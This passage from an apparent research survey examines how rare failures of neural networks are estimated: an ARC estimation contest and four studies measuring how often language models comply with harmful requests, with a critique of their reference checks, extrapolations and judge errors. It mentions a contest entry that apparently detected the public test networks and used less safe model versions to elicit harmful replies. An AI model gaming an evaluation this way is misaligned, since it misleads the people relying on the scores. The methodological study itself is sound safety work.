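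Even with strict metering, the score depended on more than the quality of the estimator. 504aldo cut the compute for the same estimates by almost a third, mainly by multiplying matrices with Strassen's algorithm, which needs fewer operations than the usual method. This improved the score from 7.8 × 10⁻⁹ to 5.4 × 10⁻⁹. The organisers allowed it, although ARC had designed the counting to reward ideas over optimised code.

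The compute budget covered only the final program, not tuning, and entrants could include tables and constants fitted on public networks. Team Puffi's analytic correction contained 90 fitted coefficients. Excluding tuning is reasonable if the constants work on any random network of the same shape, which can be tested on fresh hidden networks. But the scores are weak evidence of how much compute a new kind of network would need.

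Hidden networks also guard against entries that recognise the public ones. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question* (marius_binner), a participant pointed to an entry that used exactly the same number of FLOPs on every private network but varying numbers on the public ones. Two entries with implausibly low scores, the lower at 9.5 × 10⁻¹¹, disappeared from the leaderboard when Phase 1 closed. jamesrahenry found no published technique that could explain the scores.

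Small differences between scores may be noise. One entrant applied ten random rotations to a fixed design and found that the squared error on a single network varied by a factor of about three to five. The contest averages over many networks, and its rules provide for generating more to separate entries with close scores.

The score can't show whether a method is mechanistic, since sampling carefully spaced inputs can also beat random sampling. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) therefore offered a separate discretionary prize. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* favour mechanistic methods over those that rely heavily on sampling or fine-tuned constants.

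### From average activations to rare failures

The contest's score would fail on rare events, because squared error favours a program that always answers zero, and the 0.1 floor would widen that program's lead over plain sampling tenfold. A loss based on ratios would fix the main problem, but the discount for unused compute would also have to be removed. The discount is neutral for sampling only because squared error is inversely proportional to the number of runs. When a sampler is unlikely to get any hits, halving its runs barely changes its ratio-based loss, so the discount would reward using fewer runs.

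The rankings might not hold for very small probabilities either. The fixed designs contain about 66,000 inputs, and there is no reason to expect any of them to trigger a one-in-a-million event. They also rely on the output scaling with the input's length, but whether an output crosses a fixed threshold doesn't scale that way. Tests have shown that cumulant propagation can estimate the probabilities of such events in four-layer networks, but nobody has published a comparable test at 16 or 32 layers.

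A rare-event round would be computationally feasible. One pass through the Phase 1 network takes about 4.2 × 10⁶ FLOPs, so 10¹¹ runs would take 70 minutes on a processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second. Those runs would be enough to measure a probability of 10⁻⁹ to within 10% for all 256 output neurons at once. The same number of runs on Wu and Hilton's two-layer transformer would take about four days.

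Extending the method from random networks to trained ones is harder. Cumulant propagation works because the activations in a wide random network are nearly normal and their departures from normality follow a predictable order of size. Training can make particular high-order departures important, and the method would need information about which ones to track. The Alignment Research Center suggests supplying this information as advice that the training process updates at every step, but it hasn't shown how to do so.

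Even very small trained networks are hard to understand. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents a collection of models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest model that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into understanding the next, which has 432 parameters, and failed. A Phase 1 network has 2.1 million parameters, but they are random, so an estimator has no learned algorithm to find.

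## Checks on large models, where no full reference exists

For a language model with billions of parameters, sampling a billion long replies to just one query would take a single processor years. Researchers therefore check their estimates against much smaller samples, at probabilities high enough for failures to appear in them.

### Four studies and their references

Angell and colleagues, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate how often each of five models gives a harmful reply to each of 313 harmful requests. A separate judge model decides which replies are harmful. Pernice and Aranguri, in a 2026 forum post, estimate how often one model, Qwen 3 4B, complies with each of 200 harmful requests. Both teams sample from less safe versions of the model, which give harmful replies often enough to observe. Angell and colleagues then reweight the replies. Pernice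 and Aranguri measure the compliance rate in a series of versions that come steadily closer to the original. The logarithm of the rate falls roughly in a straight line, which they extend to the original model.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model trained on children's stories writes text that is extremely hard to read, or text that the model itself gives an extreme probability. The model is small, with eight million parameters, about an eighth as many as Wu and Hilton's four-layer transformer. A Markov chain repeatedly rewrites the end of a story, favouring extreme scores, and a later step corrects for this bias.

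The probability that a model produces a given harmful output varies from query to query. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a sample of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest such probability among tens of thousands of queries.

| Method | Event | What is random | Reference | Rarest level checked | Error measure | Claimed saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
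| Importance sampling | A judge rates the reply harmful | The reply | 10,000 replies per query | 10⁻⁴ | Log of estimate over reference | 10 to 20 times fewer samples |
| Line through safer and safer versions | The model complies | The reply | 100,000 replies per query | 10⁻⁵ | How well it sorts queries | 30 times fewer replies |
| Markov chain over stories | Extreme readability or probability | The story | 4.2 million stories | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | Width of confidence intervals | Much rarer events for the same number of tokens |
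| Forecast across queries | A query produces a given harmful output | The query and the reply | Up to 90,000 further queries | About one query in 10⁵ | Difference in powers of ten | Up to about 1,000 times fewer queries |

Each level in the fifth column corresponds to a single hit in the reference. One harmful reply in 10,000 gives a 95% confidence interval from 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴, a 220-fold range. A reference of 10,000 replies is accurate to within 10% only for probabilities of about 1% or more.

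### Agreement with larger samples

Angell and colleagues compare their estimates from 1,000 replies with reference values from 10,000, and leave out every query that produced no harmful reply in the reference run. This removes under 1% of the queries for Llama-3.2-1B, the least safe model, but 73% for Phi-4 and 82% for Olmo-3-7B. The check therefore covers the fewest queries for the models that produce harmful replies least often.

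Leaving out the zeros also favours references that are too high by luck, as with the rarest tokens on the small transformers. If a query with a true probability of 2 × 10⁻⁵ gets into the comparison, its reference is at least five times too high, so an accurate estimate looks too low by the same factor. The comparison also misses any overestimates on the omitted queries.

The method also produces estimates far below what the references can test. For one of the requests to Phi-4, it estimates a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹². A reference run with no harmful reply is consistent with any probability up to about 3 × 10⁻⁴, which is 60 million times higher.

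Liu and colleagues, who propose a rival method, re-tested this one on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 replies per estimate. The events were fairly common, so 10,000 replies gave an adequate reference for at least two of them.

| Category of request | Reference | Error of importance sampling, average of five runs | Typical error of one naive run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.6 × 10⁻² | 31% | 19% |
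| Hate and harassment | 3.8 × 10⁻² | 44% | 16% |
| Illegal goods | 2.5 × 10⁻³ | 129% | 62% |

The last column gives the relative error of naive sampling, calculated from its formula. Naive sampling would have done better in all three categories, which conflicts with the claimed tenfold saving. But the re-test probably didn't show the method at its best. In the disinformation category, the supposedly less safe sampler produced harmful replies 2.3% of the time, slightly less often than the original model, so it's hard to see how it could have helped. The result mainly shows how much the method depends on its tuning.

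A test on a small story model gives stronger evidence. The importance sampler reached a toxic ending on 45% of its runs, compared with about one in 80,000 for the original model. Yet across 40 estimates from 14,336 samples each, the standard deviation was 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, while with naive sampling it would have been 2.9 × 10⁻⁵. Making the event common didn't make the estimates more precise than naive sampling's, because the weights were so uneven.

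Liu and colleagues' best version came within 1% of the reference in this test, but that closeness is luck. The reference is based on 13 hits, so its relative error is 28%, and the average of the 40 estimates has a relative error of about 26%.

Pernice and Aranguri have larger references, but their headline result is about how well the estimates rank requests, not how accurate the probabilities are. They take requests the model never complied with in 100 replies and split them by whether it complied at least once in 100,000. Their score, AUROC, is the chance that a random request from the group with compliance gets a higher estimate than a random one from the group without, counting ties as half. Dividing every estimate by 1,000 would therefore not change the score.

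In Pernice and Aranguri's simulation, naive sampling always gives zero for requests in the group without compliance, so its AUROC is (1 + h)/2, where h is the average chance of at least one hit on the other requests. The 30-fold saving therefore applies to detecting which requests can fail. That is useful for deciding where to look, but someone who needs to know whether a failure has probability 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁵ can't assume the same saving. Pernice and Aranguri plot estimates against references for individual requests but give no average error.

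The same kind of luck probably biases the fit upward, because the fit stops at the first version with no compliant replies. If a version with a true rate of 0.3% gets into the fit, its rate measured from 100 replies is about four times too high on average. This tends to flatten the line and raise the estimate for the original model.

### Agreement between methods

Where no reference exists, researchers can compare methods with each other, but the comparison is informative only if the methods would make different mistakes. Liu and colleagues tested two samplers that made the same mistake. They set up both to find stories above a certain level of toxicity, then reused the samples to estimate how often stories pass a lower level. The estimates were 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, while the reference was 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. Both were too low because the samplers concentrated on the most toxic stories and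 missed many of the milder ones. Liu and colleagues' own method, which draws every token from the original model, gave 2.85 × 10⁻⁴ in its better versions.

The methods of Angell and colleagues and of Pernice and Aranguri could agree for a similar reason. Both use a less safe version of the model to get information about failures, so both could miss a failure that is no more common in that version than in the original.

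Dorman and colleagues checked their method by doubling the length of their Markov chains and dividing the change in each estimate by its final value. In the tails, some of these ratios were close to 1, which doesn't support their conclusion that the estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude. If an estimate rises from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷ when the run doubles, the change is 99% of the final value, so even a hundredfold increase gives a ratio close to 1. The ratio of the two estimates would have been a better measure.

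Their confidence intervals come from resampling the chains, so if every chain misses some kind of story, the intervals will be narrow and wrong. Yang and colleagues suspect that small changes to a reply make isolated kinds of failure hard to reach, and this method got no hits on their events below about 10⁻⁵. Those events depended on whether a certain token appeared, which gives a chain much less guidance than a readability score. The failure therefore casts more doubt on estimates for yes-or-no events than on the readability estimates.

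### Forecasts tested on held-out data

Jones and colleagues test their forecasts on queries that they didn't use to make them. Let p be a query's probability of producing the harmful output. They convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and assume that among the riskiest queries

ln(fraction of queries scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

with a negative a. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores and extend the line. In practice, this means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p for the riskiest query by the same factor. If the highest p is 10⁻⁶ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000, the exponent has shrunk by a third. The forecast is then about 2 × 10⁻³ for 10,000 queries and 2% for 100,000.

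In most of the tests, p is the probability of one specific harmful text, which can be computed exactly from the model's token probabilities. Of the forecasts of the highest p, 72% were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. About a third of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

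A specific text is only a proxy for harmful replies in general, so Jones and colleagues also sampled 100 to 500 replies per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a telltale keyword. The average error fell to 0.17 powers of ten. This is their most realistic check, but it also tests the most common events, since the smallest nonzero rate measurable with 500 replies is 0.2%.

Testing on held-out queries can't detect a kind of query that is too rare to appear among them. Suppose one query in a million contains a phrase that always triggers the failure. A test set of 90,000 has a 91% chance of containing none, so the forecast would probably pass, yet a billion queries would produce about 1,000 failures. Reaching billions of queries takes another four powers of ten of extrapolation, which is more than Jones and colleagues tested, although they suggest it is only slightly more.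 They also assume that future queries resemble past ones, but attackers have every reason to make them different.

Angell and colleagues also ran a weaker held-out test. They had another model reword 309 of their requests in 25 ways each, then used a random 30% of the rewordings to forecast the highest risk among the other 70%. Almost every request has rewordings in both groups, so the held-out queries closely resemble the ones used to make the forecast. The held-out values are also importance sampling estimates, so a bias in the sampler would affect both the forecast and the values it is checked against.

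### Errors below the smallest checked probability

A method could pass all these checks and still be badly wrong about the rarest failures. Suppose a model can produce a harmful reply in two ways. It can comply in the usual way, with a probability that varies by request, or lapse into strange text that happens to be harmful, with a probability of 10⁻⁶ on every request. A sampler finds only the replies in which the model complies.

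| Request | Usual compliance | Strange text | Sampler's estimate as a share of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails often | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁶ | 99.99% |
| Fails at the limit of a 10,000-reply reference | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ | 99% |
| Fails very rarely | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ | 9% |

The estimate is off by a factor of eleven on the one request that can't be checked against a reference, and checks on the other requests don't reveal this error. Extrapolating from a fitted line has the same problem, because the second kind of failure never appears at the rates used for the fit.

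Something like this does happen in language models. When Dorman and colleagues pushed their model towards hard-to-read stories, many of the most extreme ones consisted of a syllable repeated dozens of times. The model gave this text a fairly high probability, although nothing in its training data was so hard to read. Someone who had studied only moderately difficult stories would have had little reason to expect such repetition.

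A partial remedy is to concentrate the reference samples on a few requests. Angell and colleagues generated about 3.1 million replies per model, spread evenly over 313 requests. Dividing the same number among three requests would give about a million replies each, enough to measure a probability of 10⁻⁵ to within about 30%. A sample of 20 million replies, the number Pernice and Aranguri used, would measure even a probability of 10⁻⁶ more precisely than that if all the replies were to a single request. Such a test would cover very few requests, so it would complement the broad comparison, not replace it.

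### Random inputs and random replies

In the small-transformer tests, the input is random and the model always gives the same output for it. Three of the four larger studies instead fix the input and sample the reply at random. This avoids having to describe realistic text with a formula, and the exact probability of any reply can be computed from the model, as importance sampling requires. But the result applies to only one query. Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful reply was 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request and 1.5 × 10⁻³ for its riskiest rewording. If users were equally likely to choose each of the 25 rewordings, that one alone would bring the average to at least 6 × 10⁻⁵. An auditor who wants the overall failure rate has to account for randomness in both the queries and the replies.

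The events are also harder to label. A program can check exactly whether a transformer outputs "tree", but a judge can be wrong about whether a reply is harmful. If a judge mislabels one harmless reply in 10,000, a model whose true rate of harmful replies is 10⁻⁶ will appear to fail at a rate of about 10⁻⁴, and drawing more samples won't correct this. An importance sampler that rarely produces the mislabelled replies might return the correct 10⁻⁶ and look a hundred times too low by comparison. Keyword matching causes similar mistakes, since a refusal or a warning may contain the keyword.

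Single tokens also make precise references possible for larger models. Yang and colleagues estimate the probability p that a given token appears anywhere in the reply. At each step until the token appears, they add the model's probability of choosing it next to a running sum. They average this sum over many replies, and its expected value is exactly p. If the token has a probability of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ at each of 50 steps, a single reply gives an estimate of 10⁻⁹ even though the token never appears. For their rarest events, near 10⁻⁹, Yang and colleagues report relative errors of 0.7% on GPT-2 Small and 1.3% on a Gemma-2 model with 2.6 billion parameters.

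Those error figures come from the same replies as the references, so they could miss a rare context where the token becomes likely. If one reply in a million reached a point where the token had a probability of 10⁻³, that would add another 10⁻⁹ to p, and a sample of 100,000 replies would usually contain no such reply. Even so, these are by far the strongest references for a model of this size. Judged harm has no similar shortcut, because the model doesn't compute the probability that a judge will object.

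### Which small-model findings carry over

Importance sampling's advantage over naive sampling is the finding with the most support beyond the small transformers. Yang and colleagues confirmed it for tokens in random replies, down to probabilities of 10⁻⁹. For outputs judged harmful, the evidence stops at probabilities near 10⁻⁴ and is conflicting, because Liu and colleagues' re-test disagreed with the earlier result.

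Estimates can also collapse to zero on large models. Llama-3.1-8B gives a harmful reply to the illegal-goods requests once in 400 times. Liu and colleagues tested a sampler on these requests that learns to steer partly written replies towards harm, and it returned zero in all five runs of 1,024 replies each. A single naive run of that size would return zero only about 8% of the time.

Pernice and Aranguri found that extrapolation sorts requests better than importance sampling does. In Wu and Hilton's tests, importance sampling did better. The two results don't contradict each other, because Pernice and Aranguri extrapolate across versions of a model instead of from activations, and their score doesn't depend on the scale of the estimates.

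None of these studies ran ITGIS, MHIS, QLD or GA-AMLS on a large model, so the small-model rankings remain untested there, as does the finding that errors differ far more between targets than between runs. The effect of the loss function is also unknown at this scale, because each study scores its estimates differently. Much of this could feasibly be tested. In Parulekar and Liu's setting of short random inputs and single-token outputs, 2³² reference runs on a model with 2.6 billion parameters would take one processor about two months per input distribution.
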